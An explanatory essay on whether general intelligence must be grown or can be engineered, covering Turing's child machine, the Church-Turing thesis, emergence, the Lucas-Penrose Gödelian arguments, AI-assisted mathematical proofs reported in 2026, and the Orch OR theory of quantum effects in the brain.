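# Must general intelligence be grown? Quantum, biological and developmental arguments about building a mind

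## What it means to grow a mind or to engineer one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Thinkers disagree about whether engineers could design such a machine and switch it on, or whether it would have to grow in some way. The question is older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced what people now call the Turing test, the British mathematician Alan Turing asked how anyone might build a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and he considered two routes.

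In the direct approach, programmers write the adult mind. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well, and he estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion digits, so they could conceivably finish the job if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket", but Turing wanted a faster method.

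Turing's alternative was to program a machine to simulate a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that little would have to be programmed. The experimenter would build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. Part of the teaching would use reward and punishment signals to make the events that led up to them more or less likely to recur. Turing also foresaw that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what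 is going on inside".

Both routes end with a program running on a digital computer. The child machine grows up, but it is a program throughout. Turing was asking how to get the right program, whereas several of the thinkers who now say that intelligence must be grown are asking whether a program could be intelligent at all.

### What a program can do

Psychologists have no agreed definition of intelligence. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, review accounts based on processing speed, working memory and a general factor behind test scores, and find that most include problem solving. For AGI, intelligence means flexible problem solving, which is the ability, held in varying degrees, to reach goals across a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, treat cognition more broadly as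 a graded capacity to sense, process and act upon information, which lets them place slime moulds, brains and chatbots on related maps. Their definition is useful for comparing creatures, but it includes systems far simpler than AGI, which refers to intelligence in the human range.

An algorithm, or effective method, is a finite list of exact instructions, such as those for long multiplication, that a person could in principle carry out with pencil and paper in a finite number of steps and without any insight. In 1936 Turing made the idea precise by imagining a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes symbols, one square at a time, on an endless tape. A function is Turing-computable if a machine of this kind could compute it, given unlimited time and memory. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that every function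 an effective method can compute is Turing-computable. Few logicians dispute it, partly because several very different definitions of "effective" turned out to pick out the same set of functions.

The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a clerk can do by following rules, not how the clerk's brain works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* cites several well-known philosophers, including John Searle and Paul and Patricia Churchland, who inferred from it that a computer could simulate the brain. The inference is invalid, but the conclusion would follow from a stronger claim about physics, the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The philosophers Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, trace this claim to the physicists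 David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram. If this thesis is true, some program can reproduce what a brain does, including problem solving, as closely as anyone likes, because a brain is a finite physical system.

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, adds "at least probabilistically" to his version, so when chance is involved, the simulation must produce outcomes with the right probabilities but need not reproduce the one that occurred. Turing had made much the same point about the differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but if asked for the value of pi, it could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14 and so on with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

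Nobody has established the physical thesis. Copeland and Shagrir consider an even stronger version and find "not a shred of evidence" that it is false in the actual universe, yet they think it premature to call it true. Two counterexamples exist in theory, but neither has any obvious bearing on nerve cells. In one, a wave starts from a computable state and evolves in a way no Turing machine can calculate, though it is unknown whether such a starting state is physically possible. In the other, a computer on Earth runs forever while an observer falling into a rotating black hole receives the result within an hour of their own time.

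Quantum effects in the brain might make it impractically slow to simulate, but they would not by themselves make simulation impossible. Aaronson points out that an ordinary computer can run any simulation a quantum computer can, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Simulation would be impossible only if the underlying physics were uncomputable, as the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose believes. Aaronson thinks uncomputable laws would have to look radically different from those physicists now accept.

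Even if the physical thesis is true, it implies only that a suitable program exists. It doesn't establish how to find that program or whether it would run at a useful speed. Much of the discussion of growing a mind concerns these two problems.

### Senses of "grown" and "specified"

Biological growth is the formation of a living body or tissue that builds and maintains itself. Embryos grow in this sense, and so do organoids, small cultures of cells that organise themselves into something like a piece of an organ. (Engineers can have a hand in it even here. Solé and colleagues note that organoids in uniform surroundings tend to stay shapeless, while brain organoids with fluid flowing through them develop layers resembling those of the cortex.)

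In developmental growth, abilities form through long experience, usually in a body and around other people, as in childhood. Turing thought the body was unnecessary. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

A neural network is grown by training. An automatic procedure scores the network's output, adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what it does) in whatever direction would have improved the score, and repeats this a vast number of times. Engineers write the procedure but don't set the weights themselves.

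The claim that AGI must be "grown, not built" therefore depends on what "grown" means. If it means biological growth, the claim rules out every silicon machine, however it is trained. If it means development, the claim allows silicon but requires a developmental history, and a single machine that reached general intelligence without one would refute it. Once one digital mind had developed, though, its owners could copy it. If "grown" means trained, the claim is only that people will not write the working parts of an AGI by hand, which is already true of today's leading AI systems.

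"Specified" also has two meanings. A mechanism specification describes, before anyone builds the system, how its parts work. A behaviour specification describes what the system should and should not do, but not how it works inside. For a program that sorts names, "return the list in alphabetical order" specifies behaviour, while "compare neighbouring names, swap them if they are out of order, repeat until no swaps remain" specifies a mechanism. An engineer can know exactly what a system ought to do without knowing how to make it, or can write down every part of a mechanism without being able to foresee what it will do.

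Turing had already addressed an argument that rests on this confusion. The argument was that people are not machines because no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every circumstance, such as when a traffic light shows red and green at once. Turing accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. People could lack complete "rules of conduct", precepts they could consciously follow, and still be governed by "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature as they apply to a human body. To demonstrate this, he wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. The program was completely specified, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next.

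### Emergence

People who think a mind cannot be engineered often say that it is "emergent". The physicist Philip Anderson gave this idea its best-known slogan in the title of his 1972 essay, "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the rest of science from them, because each larger scale brings behaviour that needs its own concepts. This leaves open whether the behaviour of the whole follows from its parts but is too complicated to work out by reasoning alone, or does not follow from them at all.

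The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, illustrates the milder possibility. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. In a horizontal row of three live cells, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while the end ones have one each and die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come alive, so the row becomes a column. The next step turns it back into a row. Anyone can work this out on paper. A five-cell pattern called the glider moves diagonally across the grid forever, although the rules include nothing about movement. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads into a large, disordered pattern, and the philosopher Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, asks whether it will grow forever.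 As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

Bedau calls a property of a whole weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but can be derived only by simulation. He means this as a fact about the system rather than about human limits, so even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to go through the steps. (Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses a looser test, that the property is unexpected given the rules. Machine-learning researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as language models get larger.) Conway also proved that patterns in Life can form a universal Turing machine, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle. Yet any laptop can run Life, which shows that a process can be easy to program even when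 no general method can predict its outcome.

If intelligence is weakly emergent from nerve cells, there may be no way to deduce a finished mind from a theory of its parts. A builder may have to run the process, perhaps a long one, and see what comes out. This is a point in favour of growth, but a computer can run this kind of growth as long as the rules for the parts are computable.

Strong emergence is the more radical idea. Chalmers defines it as the case where truths about the whole cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the parts, so that nature needs extra fundamental laws to connect the two. Of the two kinds of emergence, only this one could put intelligence beyond the reach of a program in principle, and only if the extra laws met two conditions. They would have to change what the particles in a brain do, because otherwise a simulation of ordinary physics would already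 get every word and movement right. They would also have to be uncomputable, because otherwise a programmer who knew them could add them to the simulation.

There is little evidence of strong emergence. Bedau finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders kept citing the same roughly twenty-five-year-old papers by two authors. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's blog Backreaction (2020) objects that if strong emergence were real, some objects would behave in ways that conflict with the standard model of particle physics. This seems right about emergent behaviour, but it does not apply to a strongly emergent quality that has no effect on how particles behave, which may be the case Chalmers cares about.

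### Intelligence and consciousness

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He calls a system conscious when there is something it is like to be that system. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what seeing red is like, and that a world physically identical to ours but without experience seems coherent. He thinks a sufficiently powerful mind could deduce all other facts, including those of biology and economics, from the physical facts and the facts about consciousness.

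Intelligence, understood as flexible problem solving, depends on what a system can do. When Turing introduced rewards and punishments, he remarked that his definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". So even a sound argument that no computer could be conscious does not by itself show that no computer could be generally intelligent. It also needs the premise that only a conscious system can solve problems across the human range.

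Some people hold that premise. Pothos and Widdows come close to it when they list self-awareness, along with invention, complex inference and embodiment, among the things that go into symphonies and scientific theories. But they are generalising from how humans produce such things, which does not show that there is no other way. To defend the premise better, one would have to explain what consciousness contributes to solving a problem and why an unconscious process could not contribute the same thing. Chalmers himself leaves open whether consciousness affects matter at all, and if it does not, it cannot be what makes a problem solver succeed.

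There are five competing views on how to produce a mind. Penrose and his allies hold that human understanding goes beyond what any computation can do, and that quantum physics in the brain makes this possible. Others tie general intelligence to life, often through autopoiesis, a living system's continuous production of its own parts and boundary. A developmental camp cares less about what a mind is made of than about its history, and thinks a mind needs something like evolution followed by a childhood. Many machine-learning researchers think training a neural network is all the growth a mind needs. A few people still hope to design a mind from a specification, knowing how its parts work before they build it.

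## The claim that human reasoning cannot be computed

The best-known argument that no program could match a human mind starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas put the argument in its standard form in 1961, and Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If they are right that mathematicians can do something no Turing machine can, then either the mind is not purely physical or the physical Church-Turing thesis is false. Penrose takes the second option and looks for uncomputable physics in the brain. Most logicians think the argument fails to show that mathematicians can do anything a Turing machine can't.

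### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough for a machine to check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Gödel considered systems that include some basic arithmetic and gave every formula and proof a code number. This turns statements about what a system can prove into statements about whole numbers, and the system can express those statements itself.

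Using this coding, Gödel built for each system F a sentence G(F) that is equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G(F) in F". If F proved G(F), some number would encode the proof. F could also prove this by calculation, and so would prove the negation of G(F). A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), so no number is the code of such a proof, and G(F) is true. The first incompleteness theorem states this result in general form. Any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unproved.

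G(F) is true in the ordinary way. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski 2020) compares it to the statement that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. The logician Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that the two results are closely connected, because ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove that G(F) is true exactly when F is consistent. Much of the case against Lucas depends on that equivalence.

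### Lucas's argument

Krajewski reconstructs what Lucas wrote in 1961 as four steps.

1. A machine has a finite number of states and instructions, so it corresponds to some formal system S, and the statements it can produce are the theorems of S.
2. A machine that models a human mind must be able to produce truths of arithmetic.
3. If S is inconsistent, it is no model of a mind. If S is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence G(S), which the machine cannot produce.
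4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(S) is true. The person can do something the machine cannot, and so is not that machine. The same reasoning works against any other machine.

Adding G(S) to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

Step 1 is hard to fault, because neural networks and parallel processors make more things practical to compute but can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't. Step 2 overlooks that a person judges a statement to be true, while a machine only prints it. Krajewski repairs this by imagining a green light that comes on whenever the machine presents a statement as true.

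The argument fails at step 4. Gödel's proof shows that G(S) is true *if S is consistent*, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To do better than the machine, the person has to know that S is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before Lucas had published on the subject. Krajewski gives the example of New Foundations, a set theory by the philosopher W. V. Quine. When Krajewski wrote in 2020, nobody knew whether it was consistent, so nobody could tell whether its Gödel sentence was true, however well they understood Gödel's proof. Experts can also be confident that a system is consistent and be wrong. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system that turned out to be inconsistent.

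Perhaps people are inconsistent machines, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to them. Lucas thought this implausible. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would output that 2 and 2 make 5, while people drop a contradiction once they notice it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes him as saying that "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies". But a contradiction may be too hard for anyone to notice, just as a large program can run well for years with a bug in it. Putnam added that a faithful model of mathematicians would have to be a program that can retract what it has proved, and Gödel's theorem does not cover such programs.

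Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, complains that his critics overlook that his argument takes the form of a contest. A mechanist, who thinks the mind is a machine, proposes a particular machine as a model of Lucas's mind. Lucas asks whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent and Lucas rejects it. If the mechanist says no, the machine must be consistent, because an inconsistent machine could prove any sentence. Its Gödel sentence is therefore true, and Lucas knows a truth that the machine cannot prove.

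This argument is ingenious, but the mechanist may not know whether the machine is consistent. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, so a rule that mechanists must put forward only consistent machines assumes that they can do something no machine can, which is what Lucas set out to prove about people. The questioning also follows a routine that a machine could carry out.

Krajewski turns these observations into a theorem. Suppose Lucas has a mechanical method, such as Gödel's construction, that takes the program of any consistent machine and returns a sentence the machine cannot prove. Some machine, K, can list exactly the sentences this method ever returns. If the list were consistent, K would be consistent, and the method would have to return a sentence that K does not list. But K lists every sentence the method returns. So the list is inconsistent, and anyone who accepts all the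 method's answers accepts a contradiction. The theorem shows that nobody can prove this way that minds are not machines, but it doesn't show that they are.

Lucas's best reply is that he has no fixed method. If a mechanist keeps adding Gödel sentences, even infinitely many at once, the contest continues through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the infinite, and no algorithm can name them all. Lucas is confident that when the standard names run out, people will invent new ones "by the exercise of ingenuity". They may, but he is assuming that human ingenuity never runs out and that no program underlies it, which is what he wanted Gödel's theorem to prove.

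The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a separate difficulty in 1967. A person might be a machine without knowing which one, and nobody can write down a program's Gödel sentence without knowing the program. Lucas answers that the mechanist must name the machine, and that every mathematician in the world, with computers, could help him decipher it. That is a fair reply to a mechanist who claims to have the program, but not to one who claims only that such a program exists.

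Despite his conclusion, Lucas allowed that people might one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own, though he said in 1961 that it "would cease to be a machine". But his argument would still apply to a silicon device that runs a program, because such a device is equivalent to a Turing machine. His concession therefore matters only if the device could do something no program can.

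### Penrose's argument

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to avoid the problem of recognising that an unfamiliar system is consistent. His newer argument, which Chalmers extracted from a dialogue in the book, derives the system's soundness from the mathematician's own soundness.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures my powers of mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F.
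3. So I know that G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But if I am F, then F′ can prove whatever I can work out on the assumption that I am F, and that includes G(F′).
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning, and neither does any other formal system.

Feferman found several technical errors in Penrose's logic. He thought Penrose could repair them without changing the main case, but one of them shows why step 2 has to claim soundness, not just consistency. Penrose had written that a consistent system stays consistent when someone adds the statement that it is consistent. A counterexample is ordinary arithmetic with the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" added. This system is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. But adding the true statement that it is consistent produces a contradiction, because that statement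 implies that arithmetic, which is part of the system, is consistent too. A mathematician who wants to reason from "I am F" to the truth of G(F′) therefore needs to know that F proves nothing false.

Mathematicians may not know whether their own reasoning is sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake in it until Percy Heawood did eleven years later. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and that only what mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true should count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that Penrose never makes clear what "unassailable" means. It could mean only that mathematicians feel very sure, but they have felt very sure of falsehoods. If it means that they cannot be wrong, Penrose has to explain how they can tell when this is the case.

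Chalmers makes a more damaging objection, that step 2 produces a contradiction even without any assumption about machines. Krajewski's formal version uses a sentence S equivalent to "this mathematician is never certain of S". If she were certain of S, she would be certain that she was certain of it, and so certain that S was false, and her certainties would conflict. So if her certainties never conflict, she is not certain of S, and S is true. But if she is certain that her certainties never conflict, she can follow this argument and become certain of S, which makes S false. The contradiction comes from claiming unassailable knowledge of one's own consistency, together with modest assumptions such as that she is certain of what follows from her certainties. Penrose blames the contradiction in step 6 on the assumption that the mind is a formal system, but step 2 is enough to cause it.

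Penrose replied that his argument needs only the assumption that I am F, not that I know it, and that the contradiction disappears if one considers only simple arithmetical sentences like G(F). Krajewski thinks this reply fails. If I am F without knowing it, I cannot infer that F is sound from knowing that I am sound, because I might examine F without recognising that I am F.

Putnam similarly objected that *Shadows of the Mind* overlooks a program that anyone can read but that is too complicated for anyone to understand. Penrose had considered the possibilities that mathematicians know their program without knowing that it is theirs, and that they don't know it at all. Krajewski imagines a robot called Luke, the product of many generations of robot evolution on the Moon, whose mathematical ability exactly equals Lucas's. Human scientists could print out Luke's program and still have no idea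 whether it was consistent. Trained neural networks make the example less fanciful, since their builders can list every weight but can't say what the network will prove.

Penrose finds a hidden algorithm of this sort unbelievable, because mathematics is built from simple, transparent steps that anyone can check. Krajewski grants that Penrose's conclusion would follow if every system able to do human mathematics had to be this transparent. Gödel did not prove that premise, though it is natural for a mathematician to believe it. The steps of a finished proof can be transparent even if the process that found them is not.

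### What Gödel concluded

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he didn't think his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture he drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle. Both could be true. Gödel rejected the second possibility because he was convinced that mathematics contains no permanently unanswerable questions. Lucas takes this as an endorsement of his own view, but Gödel was relying on an extra premise that his theorem doesn't establish.

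Even the weaker conclusion needs some interpretation. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who pointed out that it is not obvious what it means for a mind to be a Turing machine. People joke, forget and change the subject, and mathematics is only part of what they produce.

Gödel also told the logician Hao Wang that there might exist, and people might even discover empirically, a theorem-proving machine equal to human mathematical intuition, but that nobody could prove it was equal or that all its theorems were correct. This may be the debate's most useful result for the choice between growing a mind and specifying one. Gödel's theorem allows for a machine as good as human mathematicians, but its builders could not write down a design and prove that it matched all of human mathematical reasoning and would never go wrong. They could still come across such a machine by evolution, training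 or luck.

### Insight without rules

Many people who reject the Gödelian argument still doubt that mathematical insight is algorithmic. Feferman, for example, found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, though he thought Penrose's proof did nothing to support that opinion. He based it on how mathematicians work, and thought it ridiculous to suppose that they find proofs as a machine could, by generating every possible proof in a formal system until they reach the right one. They rely on heuristics, experience and inspiration, for which there are no general rules, and he held that machines cannot share the understanding this requires.

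Lucas makes a similar claim about art. He says Titian and Bach each had a recognisable style but kept breaking out of it in ways that followed no earlier rule and yet seem right in retrospect. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, who argue that only organisms can be generally intelligent, appeal to Andrew Wiles's account of how he proved Fermat's last theorem.

Accounts like these are good evidence that mathematicians don't consciously follow a recipe, but introspection is poor evidence about whether an algorithm operates below awareness. In Turing's terms, someone can lack rules of conduct and still be subject to laws of behaviour. The looser claim becomes testable only if it makes a prediction, and the natural one is that programs will not find proofs that require real insight.

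### The AI proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers by the next day. Nobody has to trust Claude to trust the result because, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small core program tests each step against basic logical axioms, and programmers have written versions of that program in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

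Alpöge guided much of the work, starting from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a similar question in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument relies on a trick from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. In a statement quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right analogy and that Claude then moved ahead of him. A long chain of transformations called theta lifts replaced Stepanov's trick. Claude proposed that the chain have about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected that detail alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

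Two other results seem, from the published record, to have needed less human direction. OpenAI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), published its models' October proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. The answer is no, and an internal model found the counterexample, which Anthropic's researchers confirmed, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

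These proofs refute the prediction that no program can find a proof that requires insight, at least if mathematicians' expectations are a guide to which problems require it. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or an unsuspected connection between fields. About a month before the proof, he suggested that it would need something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. Claude is a program whose weights are a finite list of numbers, and running it consists of arithmetic and some random choices, so whatever it contributed came from computation.

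A defender of non-algorithmic insight could say that the insight was Alpöge's. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. The comparison seems fair for the choice of analogy, but it doesn't account for the steps that Alpöge could not yet explain, and it fits the invariant subspace result poorly. Another defence is that Claude borrowed its insight from the human mathematics in its training data. Claude no doubt learned a great deal there, but if a program can absorb insight from examples and use it on a problem that had defeated everyone who wrote them, then a program can have insight.

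The 2026 proofs do not affect the strict Gödelian argument. Gödel's theorem allows machines to prove theorems inside a formal system. Lean is such a system, and if it is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. A program that listed every possible Lean proof, shortest first, would also have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis eventually, though far too slowly to be useful. Claude and Alpöge needed about six weeks. The proofs are evidence about what programs can find in a reasonable time, whereas Lucas and Penrose were arguing about what programs could do with unlimited time.

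No list of theorems, human or artificial, could settle the strict question of whether human reasoning can be computed, because a program can reproduce any finite list. When a critic pointed this out, Lucas answered that he was concerned with what a mind could go on to do. Claude's proofs also don't show that human brains compute, because Claude may reach the same theorems in a different way from humans.

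### Whether a proof without understanding counts

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the Riemann proof, but not because they doubted it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, that mathematics aims to answer the question "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tao accepts that the models solve open problems but says they do so without understanding and cannot explain their proofs. A column in The New Indian Express quotes him as saying that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work.

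This is a strong complaint about how AI companies do mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the discipline's best-known prize, who grant that AI can solve major open problems but object to companies treating those problems as benchmarks. The complaint is a much weaker defence of non-algorithmic insight. Either Claude proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics without understanding, in which case understanding is less necessary for solving hard problems than Feferman thought, or it had some understanding, in which case a program can understand.

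A better version of the defence appears in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), which argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know. If so, a machine that only answered questions would be missing part of general intelligence, namely knowing which questions to ask. But it wouldn't follow that no program could know which questions to ask.

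The complaint that nobody understands the Riemann proof also soon became outdated. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then set out the core argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof, which is to construct objects that must be highly divisible yet cannot be large, and to exploit the tension between these properties. By 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley had a six-page account, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) presents as a distillation of the proof for human readers. The proof therefore did contain an idea that people could understand, and people did much, but not all, of the work of extracting it. Rubinstein wrote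 his longer exposition with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, according to Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026), and the 265-page draft still had gaps.

The remaining part of the looser claim is about inventing concepts. Mathematicians distinguish proving statements from theory building, which means creating frameworks that make it clear why statements are true. Negative numbers, which make it possible to subtract three from two, are a simple example. Riemann's own achievement was to pose the problem. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis combined ideas people had already toyed with, while the Riemann proof seems at first glance to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of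 the Riemann proof is new theory and how much is existing technique on an enormous scale.

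## The claim that the brain depends on quantum effects

Penrose found nothing in the accepted laws of physics that could be his uncomputable process, so he proposed a new law for the part of quantum mechanics that physicists agree about least. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff then suggested where in a nerve cell it might operate. Other scientists have proposed quantum processes in the brain that need no new physics.

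Quantum mechanics governs the chemistry of everything, including silicon chips, so every brain depends on it in a weak sense. The disputed proposals make the stronger claim that delicate quantum states, like those engineers struggle to preserve in quantum computers, last long enough in the brain to affect what a person thinks or experiences.

### Superposition, collapse and decoherence

A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of states that would normally exclude one another, such as being in one place and being in another. While nothing disturbs the object, its state changes smoothly and predictably according to Schrödinger's equation. But a measurement of its position always finds it in one place, and the theory gives only the probability of each result. Physicists call this jump from several possibilities to one "collapse", and they disagree about whether it is a real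 event. Objects can also be entangled, which means that describing each one separately doesn't fully describe their joint state.

Decoherence is the loss of a quantum state's distinctive behaviour through contact with its surroundings. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) gives the example of a tiny grain in water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. A water molecule that bounces off the grain barely moves it but carries away almost all the information about its position. The grain then behaves as if it were in one place or the other. Engineers use vacuum and extreme cold to protect quantum computers from such collisions. The brain is warm and wet, and *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) gives decoherence as the main reason to doubt that it is a quantum computer.

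### Orchestrated objective reduction

The best-developed quantum theory of the mind is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) sets it out roughly as follows.

1. Mass curves space-time, so an object superposed in two places puts space-time into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose thinks this is unstable and collapses by itself, without any measurement. He calls such a collapse objective reduction.
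2. The average time before collapse is t = ħ/E<sub>G</sub>. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E<sub>G</sub> is roughly the energy it would take to pull one copy of the object away from the other against their mutual gravity. A single isolated electron might stay superposed for thousands of years, but a 10-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than 10<sup>-43</sup> seconds.
3. In the brain, the superposed objects are tubulins. These proteins make up microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that serve as scaffolding inside cells. The electric charge in a tubulin can shift one way or the other, and the shift moves its atomic nuclei by about their own diameter.
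4. Signals arriving at a neuron organise, or "orchestrate", a superposition that spreads over many tubulins and, through junctions between cells, over many neurons. While it lasts, the tubulins perform something like a quantum computation.
5. When the superposition reaches the threshold in step 2, it collapses. The collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and the tubulin states it leaves behind influence whether neurons fire.
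6. The outcome of the collapse is not random, as it would be in standard quantum theory, but no algorithm could calculate it.

Only step 6 is uncomputable. Hameroff and Penrose describe everything up to the collapse as deterministic and algorithmic. They attribute the choice of outcome to "non-computational new physics" but have no equation for it, and in the current form of Penrose's collapse theory even the exact moment of collapse is random. Nobody has worked out this step, though it is the part of Orch OR that matters most for the Gödelian argument.

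In the formula in step 2, Hameroff and Penrose set t to 25 milliseconds, the length of one cycle of the 40-per-second brain waves that are among the best-known signs of consciousness. E<sub>G</sub> is then ħ/t, or about 4 × 10<sup>-33</sup> joules. A carbon nucleus in a superposition of two positions about one nuclear width apart contributes Gm²/a, or about 10<sup>-47</sup> joules, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus and a is its radius. Collapse after 25 milliseconds therefore requires about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> nuclei, which Hameroff and Penrose put at about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins. A neuron has roughly 10<sup>9</sup> tubulins, so if one in a thousand takes part, the superposition has to cover 20,000 neurons.

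Twenty-five milliseconds is a very long time for a quantum state of that size to survive in a warm brain. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose proposed a version in which each collapse sets off an oscillation at the difference between two higher frequencies, just as two slightly mistuned violins produce a slow throb. Vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would give a beat of 40 cycles a second. The superposition would then need to last only about 10<sup>-7</sup> seconds.

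The faster version requires a larger E<sub>G</sub> because t is shorter. A time of 10<sup>-7</sup> seconds is 250,000 times shorter than 25 milliseconds, so if E<sub>G</sub> rises in proportion to the number of tubulins, collapse needs about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> of them. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) gives 10<sup>15</sup>. If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins would require 5 billion neurons, or about 5% of the brain. Hameroff and Penrose warn that all their figures are extremely rough, but the faster version clearly needs a much larger quantum state, though one that doesn't have to last as long.

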